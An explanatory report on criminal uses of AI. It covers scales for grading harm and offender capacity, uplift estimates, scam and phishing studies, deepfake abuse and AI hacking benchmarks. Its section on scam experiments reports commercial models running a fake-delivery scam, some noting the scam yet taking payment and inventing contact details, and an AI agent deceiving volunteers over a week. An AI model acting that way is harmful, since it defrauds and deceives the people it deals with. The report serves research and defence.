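# Criminal use of AI, from petty fraud to weapons of mass destruction

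## How AI-assisted crimes are graded by harm

AI-assisted crime is any offence in which the offender uses an AI system as a tool, whether to write a deceptive message, copy a voice, find a weakness in software or get advice on building a weapon. The harm varies widely. The Washington Post reported in March 2023 that an elderly Canadian couple sent a scammer 21,000 Canadian dollars (about US$15,000) after a phone call in what sounded like their son's voice, probably an AI copy. A cyberattack can do far more harm. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, years before the current kind of AI model could have helped them.

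Most of the crimes that people now commit with AI existed before it, as the Ukrainian blackout shows, so the useful question is how much AI adds. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, focuses on three abilities in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* Models can generate realistic audio, video and images with little effort. They can plan, and combine their plans with web search. They can also work as agents, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, which could let a criminal scheme run at large scale without supervision.

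AI-assisted crimes fall into four main grades by the damage a bad case can do. The lowest covers everyday offences such as fraud, impersonation and sexual image abuse, which usually harm one person or household. The second covers data extortion and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment, often while also threatening to publish stolen files. The victim is typically an organisation, and its customers or patients suffer too. The third covers attacks on infrastructure such as water and power systems, where one break-in can cut off a service that thousands of people need. The highest covers weapons of mass destruction, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Conventional violence by individuals, such as a bombing by someone who asked a chatbot for advice, ranks between infrastructure attacks and CBRN weapons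 because it is meant to kill, unlike most infrastructure attacks, but cannot spread from victim to victim as a disease can.

This ordering is rough, and researchers have tried to make it more exact by measuring the harm, the offender, or the type of crime.

### Harm per event

A recent and detailed scale of harm comes from a Delphi study, which is a survey in several rounds: experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk on five levels. Their rubric describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic institutions. The columns that matter most for crime are these:

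| Level | People | Direct financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Local disruption, up to a city-wide power cut |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function |
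| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power, or a whole country loses the internet |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Several countries lose power |

Of the two opening cases, the Canadian couple's loss is "minor" on this scale, and the Ukrainian blackout, which hit many towns at once, is probably only one level higher, at "substantial". The levels are wide. "Severe" runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so a bomb in a crowded building could share a grade with an epidemic that kills 900,000 people. The levels also don't depend on the type of crime. A chemical attack that killed a dozen people and a ransomware attack that cost one company $5 million would both be "substantial".

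The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications. They rated only the risks they felt competent to judge, and 84 of them claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert spread 100 percentage points across all five levels, so they could record beliefs such as "probably substantial, with a small chance of something far worse". They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as now, and one in which both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

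Weapons and cyberattacks were level with the two highest-rated risks, averaging 3.49 out of 5, about halfway between substantial and severe. On average, the experts estimated a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance with practical efforts. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than picked any other risk.

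The one-in-five chance of a million deaths, or of something the rubric treats as equivalent, is an average of beliefs, not a measured frequency or a forecast of crime. The category includes both autonomous weapons built by states and lone people misusing an ordinary chatbot, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the two separately. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters, the people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a much stricter definition that started at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel broadly agrees with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which would still allow a true figure nearer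 2% than 20%.

A deeper problem with the rubric is that its levels group different kinds of harm without a consistent rate of conversion between them. The top of "substantial" equates 99 deaths with $100 million, or roughly $1 million per death, while the bottom of "catastrophic" equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge a similar mismatch in placing "authoritarian lock-in" alongside a million deaths, since they suspect that 100 million would be closer. They also first set the minimum for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They did not fill the gap this left in the financial scale, so a $50 billion loss has no level.

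It is also unclear whether a level describes one event or the total harm over the five years. The rubric's examples, such as a power cut or a privacy breach, seem to be single events, but some panellists added up the harm from many. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently the $100 billion floor divided by five. By that count, small frauds together already belong in the top level, though hardly any single fraud would get past level 2.

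### The offender's capacity

Security researchers often grade the attacker and leave the damage aside. RAND, a US research organisation, published a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC) in 2024, in a report on how AI companies can stop thieves from stealing their models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same definitions:

| Level | Roughly equal to | Time | Budget | Who runs such operations |
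|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders |
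| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, for a handful of top priorities |

The scale grades operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A gang that runs a careful OC3 intrusion against one company may also launch crude OC2 attacks against thousands of others. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum, with no sharp steps between them.

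Each level is defined by equivalent amounts of people, time and money, so AI could move an operation up the scale without the offender hiring anyone. If agents do the work of nine skilled colleagues, one hacker has something like an OC3 team. The match is only partial because RAND's definition of OC3 also assumes major attack infrastructure that the group built beforehand, which a capable model does not supply by itself.

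A higher OC level does not imply a more harmful crime. OC3 alone contains ransomware gangs, terrorists, commercial spies and disgruntled employees, whose aims have little in common. Weak attackers can also succeed when the victim is careless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security experts how feasible various ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets would be at each level. The experts judged several of them feasible even at OC1, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

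A single scale also hides which resources an offender lacks. RAND's researchers say they combined funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale to keep comparisons simple. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead proposes describing offenders by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The difference matters most outside hacking. A trained biologist with no money needs quite different help from an AI model than a rich group with no biologist, and a single number doesn't show this. Zhang argues that AI developers often leave such assumptions about offenders unstated when they test their models, which makes it unclear which offenders a test result applies to. The OC scale at least requires testers to name a level, and it remains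 the common vocabulary for break-ins.

### Ranking by type of crime

An older exercise ranked crimes directly. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped bring together 31 people from universities, police, defence, government and business for two days. In small groups, they sorted possible AI crimes on four measures: harm to victims, gain to the criminal, achievability, and difficulty of defeat. The organisers then added harm to gain, added achievability to difficulty of defeat, and kept the lower of the two sums, so a crime could rank high only if it was both damaging and likely to work.

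Audio and video impersonation ranked highest. The top group also included the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news.

The first prediction has proved the most accurate. In 2019 criminals could fake a person reading a fixed script, and the delegates expected interactive fakes to come later. UK AISI now treats impersonation scams as an existing use of AI and studies settings in which the synthetic voice or face responds to the victim. Tailored phishing, where a message imitates a trusted sender to obtain a password or plant malicious software, has also arrived. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives more convincing phishing emails as its example of what a low-skilled attacker gets from AI. Driverless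 vehicles have become less of a worry, at least among people who catalogue AI risks. None of the 24 risk descriptions in the Delphi study mentions them.

The 2019 list misjudged some crimes. Delegates put cyberattacks driven by machine learning in the middle group because they doubted that criminals could carry them out. By late 2025, the Delphi panel's most common worry was the risk category that includes these attacks. The list omitted biological and chemical weapons. Delegates also rated AI-assisted stalking as low in harm because each case concerns one person and they saw no meaningful way to scale it up. That reasoning is worrying because cheap automation lets criminals target many people individually.

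Another limit is that the results show which crimes looked worse than others but not how much worse, because each group placed its crimes on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with a few at the extremes and most in the middle.

### Expected harm, baseline and uplift

To compare a common small crime with a rare terrible one, it helps to count attempts as well as outcomes. Expected harm does this:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

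Suppose a fraud gang contacts 1,000 people, 2% of them pay, and each victim loses $5,000. That makes 20 victims and $100,000 in losses. If an AI tool doubles both the number of people the gang can contact and the share who pay, the gang reaches 2,000 people and 4% of them pay. The harm quadruples to 80 victims and $400,000 in losses.

The $100,000 is the baseline, the level of crime or success to expect without AI. Uplift is how much better an offender does with AI than with the other tools available, such as web search. In this example, AI therefore added $300,000 of harm. When a news report says that a gang "used AI", readers can easily make the mistake of attributing the whole $400,000 to AI.

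Uplift can come through any of the factors. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and they distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift raises the chance of success, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift lets attackers reach larger, richer or better-defended victims. The factors can move in opposite directions. If wary victims halved the gang's success rate to 1% while AI let it contact ten times as many people, its takings would still rise from $100,000 to $500,000.

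Researchers usually test AI for such effects with an uplift study, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as a controlled trial that compares how one group does on a task with the model and another does without it. Such a trial of the fraud gang might correctly measure a doubled success rate, but it would miss the doubling in attempts that makes the total increase fourfold. This omission matters a great deal for fraud but hardly at all for crimes where the offender gets one try.

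The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison. Zhang uses the related term marginal risk for the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do, and warns that results mislead unless everyone measures from the same baseline, which is often hard to establish. An offender who already has a search engine or last year's AI model gains less from a new model than one who has nothing. Murray and colleagues take their baseline as negligible or no use of AI, which suits the question of what AI has done to crime as a whole but not whether one more model makes things worse. Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't settle how much uplift is too much, and some company safety policies refer to "material uplift" without putting a number on it.

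Crimes that each do little harm can add up to a large total. On the Delphi rubric, a $5,000 loss is "negligible" and one gang's $400,000 is "minor". But 250 such gangs would take $100 million from 20,000 people, which is where "severe" begins, even though each crime would still be graded "negligible". Uplift for everyday offences therefore deserves attention even when it looks trivial case by case, especially since UK AISI expects AI to extend crime attempts to a wider range of targets.

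At the most harmful end of the range, attempts are very rare but each success does enormous harm. An attack with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths, though the actual toll would almost always be zero. Such averages are useful for setting priorities, but they convey the stakes poorly and depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. RAND researchers point out that when many groups try the same difficult attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is well above the chance for any single try. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

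The grades are not stages that an offender passes through. The fraud gang in the example makes more money by making more calls, which neither teaches it to run a laboratory nor gives it a reason to want one. A bomber may never have committed fraud. Ransomware and infrastructure attacks can start with the same kind of break-in, but their later steps differ because a ransomware gang wants payment and a saboteur wants to cut the power. AI also helps some attackers more than others, but Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency in their numerical models of cyber harm for it to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. An AI model that greatly helps with one grade of crime may do almost nothing for the next, so the uplift has to be measured separately for each.

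## Fraud, impersonation and sexual image abuse

Everyday crime is the easiest kind of AI crime to study, because a researcher can send a fake scam email to thousands of people without hurting anyone. The number of attempts also matters most for this kind of crime, so it is useful to know which parts of the work used to limit how many scams a criminal could attempt.

### The steps of a scam

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer courts or befriends a stranger online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, including many trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to send the messages. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims, contacting them and winning their trust, almost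 entirely by typed chat. The other 13% talked victims into investing, laundered the money and ran the business.

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still limits the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Searching the web and summarising someone's job and interests | Learning who has money and is willing to talk |
| Making contact | Writing varied opening messages in any language | Convincing accounts, often set up with bought identities |
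| Building trust | Answering many people for weeks; a fake voice or face for short calls | Victims who insist on checking who they are dealing with |
| Getting paid | Drafting the request and faking endorsements | Working payment accounts, and skill in closing large sums |
| Laundering the money | Little, on present evidence | Accounts and wallets that police can trace and freeze |

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that scam workers used ChatGPT daily to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to hold several conversations at once, and nobody described an AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was cost. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, but that may change soon because model prices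 keep falling.

AI does much less for the last two steps. Gangs hand promising victims to senior staff, since one clumsy request for money can waste weeks of grooming. The fake investment websites were already cheap (one survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200). Laundering depends on controlling accounts, and here the police can seriously disrupt the gangs. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that US prosecutors had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites.

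### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), published that April, gave the first official US count of AI-related online crime. The public reports online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information in 2025. The victims reported losing $893 million. That is 2.2% of about a million complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses.

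| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
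| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses, about $112,000 each on average.

The FBI thinks these figures miss a lot. It says the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses suggests that many victims don't realise how much AI a scam may involve. But the gap alone can't show that, because it would also exist if most investment scams used no AI. The insider interviews are better evidence. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment fraud that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and their workers apparently use ChatGPT every day. Victims can't tell from a fluent message that a worker used AI to improve a clumsy draft.

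The count can also be too high. It covers complaints that mention AI, which could include cases where the victim only suspected its use or the scammer was advertising an "AI trading" product. About 40% of the AI-related complaints fall under none of the crime types in the FBI's breakdown, against about 24% of complaints overall, so some of them may mention AI only incidentally. Even when the scammer did use AI, ordinary translation software might have worked as well, so not all of the loss can be attributed to AI. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm that AI added, and a better estimate requires comparing scams with and without it.

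### Phishing experiments

Phishing is the easiest scam to compare in this way, and it is also a common first step in breaking into an organisation. Most phishing sends one generic message to thousands of people. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its target, works better but used to take a person's time.

In the largest test of AI-written spear phishing, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Their software looked up each target online, and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote an email to suit that person. The click rate for these emails was 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. Emails that a phishing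 researcher tailored by hand to 100 staff had a click rate of 24.2%.

The study's headline finding that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate probably overstates the gain. Staff with no public information online could receive only generic emails, so the generic groups consisted mostly of different people from the personalised group. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who did have an online presence, and 3.3% to 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and the amount of public information. Compared with these staff, the gain looks closer to a doubling, though each of these smaller groups had only about 100 people. Other features of the study would tend to make the gain look smaller, as the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming and the models were far weaker than the best available.

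Cost matters more than click rate. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $0.30 per click. The human spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click, which comes to nearly $10 at a wage of $20 an hour. The handmade emails were clicked 2.4 times as often but cost about 30 times as much per click.

A smaller test found no gap between AI and experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails, the control, got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%. With about 25 people per group, each of the higher rates could be off by some 20 points. The rates also don't predict how often people would click in real inboxes, because the volunteers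 had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and had told them where they worked or studied and in what field. This made them easier to look up and perhaps readier to click. The result does show that 2024 models could write phishing emails about as well as the experts under the same conditions.

Older people are frequent targets, but the evidence on them is more limited. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from seniors' groups in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least once. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show how many would have clicked on human-written emails.

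### Scam conversations

Romance scams, unlike phishing emails, depend on keeping someone interested for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this by having 22 volunteers text with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. With the AI, 46% complied (about ten people), compared with 18% (about four) with the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

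The comparison favoured the AI because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the study dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to it. The study still answers the objection that a chatbot would give itself away within a few days, since the agent recovered when some volunteers had doubts.

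*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI phone caller on 240 people playing the part of a company secretary. The caller got 124 of them (52%) to disclose sensitive information, though the information was fake, so they had nothing to lose by giving it away. The success rate fell as the researchers gave participants stricter instructions about protecting the information, but it never reached zero.

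All this assumes that a commercial model will carry out the scam. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, where the furniture is free but the buyer must pay $70 for a delivery that never comes. The instructions never used the word "scam" and included no trick to get around the models' safety training. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. This shows that most of the models would carry out the scam, but it is weak evidence of how many people would pay, because the buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture.

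xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which ruined the scam without an outright refusal. In 133 conversations, the seller model mentioned a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. Only buyers who wanted to know whom they were paying often held out, and 21% of them paid when the seller stayed in role. Some models persuaded these buyers by inventing a name and a phone number that a real buyer could have called. Squire also left out setting up marketplace and payment accounts, which a real scammer would have to do.

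### Cloned voices and faces

Scammers who imitate a particular person can exploit a victim's trust in that person. In "distress" scams, like the call to the Canadian couple in 2023, the scammer imitates a relative's voice and begs for money. Victims who believed AI was involved reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI, less than 1% of all AI-related losses. Losses can be much larger when the target is a company. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of senior colleagues.

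The FBI has evidence going back to 2023 of criminals posing as members of Congress, White House staff and cabinet officials, according to the National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The impersonators text a target, move the conversation to an encrypted app and send AI-generated voice messages. They then ask for a wire transfer, copies of personal documents, an introduction to someone the target knows, or a login code that gives them the target's contact list. The introductions and contact lists give them new people to deceive.

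Listening carefully is a poor defence against AI scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short scam-call recordings to 22 people, half with AI voices and half with human voices reading the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices had too. The test used generic voices, so it didn't measure whether people can spot a copy of a relative's voice, or whether anyone would have paid.

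### Forged receipts, photographs and identity documents

AI image tools have also made it easy to fake receipts and evidence of damaged goods. The expense-software company AppZen told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that AI fakes made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had caught that September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen sells fraud detection and so benefits from a high figure, but an increase is plausible because anyone can now make a receipt by describing it. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that a customer in China had sent a seller of live crabs AI-made footage of dead ones to get a refund. The seller noticed errors in the footage, and the police detained the customer for eight days.

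Criminals can use fake identity documents to open accounts. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media described OnlyFake, a service that sold images of fake passports and driving licences for $15 and advertised its use of neural networks. A 404 Media reporter used one of the images to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. By 2026 the FBI listed identification documents among the things scammers make with AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

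People could already do all of this with photo-editing software, but AI reduces the skill and time it takes. The difference is probably largest for people who would never have learned to edit a photo and who cheat a shop or an employer once or twice. Many of these tools are ordinary consumer apps, and UK AISI expects criminal use to grow as companies make models small enough to run on phones.

### Sexual image abuse

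Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images of real people. Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted doing it to someone else. Rates appear to be higher among young people. The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew a victim, and one in 17 said they had been one. Both surveys can miss victims who don't know that such images of them exist.

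Some offenders use sexual images for blackmail, known as sextortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The FBI does not say how many of the images were fake. About 2% of complaints about extortion of any kind (1,764) mentioned AI. This likely undercounts the cases where AI made the threat possible, but offenders do not need AI if they have a real image or claim to have one, and most sextortion probably still works this way.

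Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm sextortion does. The 11,316 people under 20 who reported it lost about $115 each on average, so any ranking by financial loss would put them near the bottom. The FBI describes offenders who threaten to publish images unless victims send more, and victims who are too ashamed, afraid and confused to ask for help. Deepfakes put more people at risk, because someone who has never shared an intimate picture can now face the same threat.

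### Crimes that need no physical presence

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks which types of crime AI agents will affect first. One answer is crimes with no physical step, such as phishing, because software can copy a conversation a thousand times for a few dollars. On this argument, burglary should change late, because a burglar can be in only one house at a time and might get caught there. Crimes that mix physical and non-physical steps should fall somewhere in between.

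The gold-courier scam is a good test because it mixes the two. A caller posing as technical support or a government official persuades the victim to convert their savings into cash or gold, and a courier comes to collect it. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about this scam in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. AI could multiply the calls, but a courier must still collect in person and risk arrest. So the argument seems right about the number of crimes but less reliable about the total harm, because better research and more persuasive calls would let a gang send its existing couriers to richer victims.

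Romance baiting shows a different weakness in the argument. The crime looks purely digital to the victim, but it has depended on buildings full of workers. In April 2026 an operation by Dubai police, the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security led to at least 276 arrests and closed at least nine scam centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). If a gang replaced its typists with AI agents, police would have far fewer people to arrest and no compound to raid. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to push gangs in that direction. AI can therefore remove the physical part of a crime that used to need one, which would also leave no trapped workers to escape and testify.

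### Old scams, larger totals

Many of these crimes are old and criminals already had good tools for them, so it is reasonable to think that AI mostly speeds them up. *PhishGen* (2026) compares phishing websites built by 14 AI models with 64 ready-made kits from criminals. The kits worked 57.8% of the time and the AI-built sites 38.7%, although three models beat the kits and the best, GPT-4.1, reached 89.7%. At the German university, a generic AI-written email did no better than one written by a person. The FBI's totals for reported losses don't show an obvious AI effect either. They rose 26% in 2025, but they had risen about 64% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

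Speed increases the total amount of fraud where labour had limited it. Romance scammers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because weeks of a worker's time cost more than those people are likely to pay. Heiding and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that phishing earned so little that only people with a strong taste for risk would attempt it, and they estimate that automation raises its profits up to 50-fold in large campaigns. That estimate comes from an economic model, and nobody has observed such an increase. But the cost of $0.03 per personalised email was measured, and it makes it worthwhile to target individually thousands of people who previously received only generic emails.

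The case that AI changes the total amount of fraud is fairly strong for phishing. It is weaker for scams that rely on long conversations, since the best experiment had 22 participants and gangs were still using forced labour in 2025. If AI agents make it worthwhile to continue conversations that scammers now drop, the new victims will mostly be people with less money to lose. Someone who loses $70 on a sofa is unlikely to file a complaint with the FBI, so reported losses could leave out much of the growth.

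## How much of a computer break-in AI can do in tests

A convincing phishing email may be most of the work in a fraud, but in a break-in at a company it only gets the attacker one employee's login. The rest of the break-in is technical work that used to require a skilled person. Researchers measure how much of this work AI models can do alone by testing them on hacking puzzles, real software and simulated company networks.

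### The steps of an intrusion

The attack chain is the sequence of steps an intruder must complete, from choosing a victim to causing damage. Suppose a criminal attacks Brackwater Tiles, an invented manufacturer with 200 employees.

1. Finding a target: the criminal looks for companies with weak points that face the internet, and sees that Brackwater's website runs outdated software.
2. Getting in: the criminal breaks in through that software, or tricks an accounts clerk into giving up a password. Either way, they now control one computer or one ordinary account.
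3. Gaining rights: the clerk's account opens only the clerk's own files, so the criminal looks for a flaw or a stored password that gives them an administrator's powers.
4. Moving through the network: the customer records are on a different machine, and the criminal may have to take over several others to reach it, often gaining new rights on each.
5. Taking or damaging data: the criminal copies the records out, deletes them or locks them.

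Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyber harm this way. If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 77% of the time. A modest gain at every step therefore helps an attacker a lot, but even a huge gain at one step doesn't help if another step always fails. Getting in is different because only one route has to work. If phishing has a 30% chance and the outdated software a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

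No common test covers every step of a break-in. Puzzles test single skills. Tests on real software mostly cover the flaws that let an attacker in or give them more rights. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, combine many steps but usually start with the attacker already inside.

### Hacking puzzles

In a "capture the flag" challenge, contestants break into a small, deliberately flawed program or website to retrieve a secret text, the flag. Researchers like these challenges because each answer is either right or wrong. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. Top models solved about 60% of them in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum that the set no longer distinguishes between strong models, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen cyber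 benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. On apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with one to three years in security, the success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science department, DSIT. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI recorded a similar jump on its own challenges, from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

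AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The exact rate is uncertain because there are only six of these long tasks, and because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

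Puzzles are easier than crime in one important respect, because the contestant knows the author made sure there is a solution. A criminal looking at Brackwater's website doesn't know whether there is any way in.

### Flaws in real software

To take advantage of a software flaw (a vulnerability), an attacker has to find it and then write code that uses it (an exploit). A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at the other. BountyBench, a 2025 test, used real systems with flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The best AI agents of the time found flaws in at most 12.5% of cases.

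Harder and larger tests followed. Epoch AI describes most of the tests below. The security company Irregular built FrontierCyber and used it in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Material | What counts as success | A leading result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in real programs | Crashing the program, given a description of the flaw | Mythos Preview, close to the maximum |
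| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome | Progress up a 16-rung ladder that ends with running the attacker's own code | GPT-6 Astra, 100% |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Running the attacker's own code, with standard protections off | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% |
| SCONE-Bench | 405 cryptocurrency programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | Finding and exploiting the flaw | Mythos Preview, every flaw tested |
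| FrontierCyber | Current off-the-shelf software and devices, with no planted flaws | Reaching a security goal by any route | GPT-6 Astra, 86 of 226 challenges |

Two of these scores are misleading without more detail. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen information about the flaws in the test during training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. The model is therefore much less reliable on unfamiliar flaws than its perfect score suggests, though it still scored more than three times as high as its predecessor.

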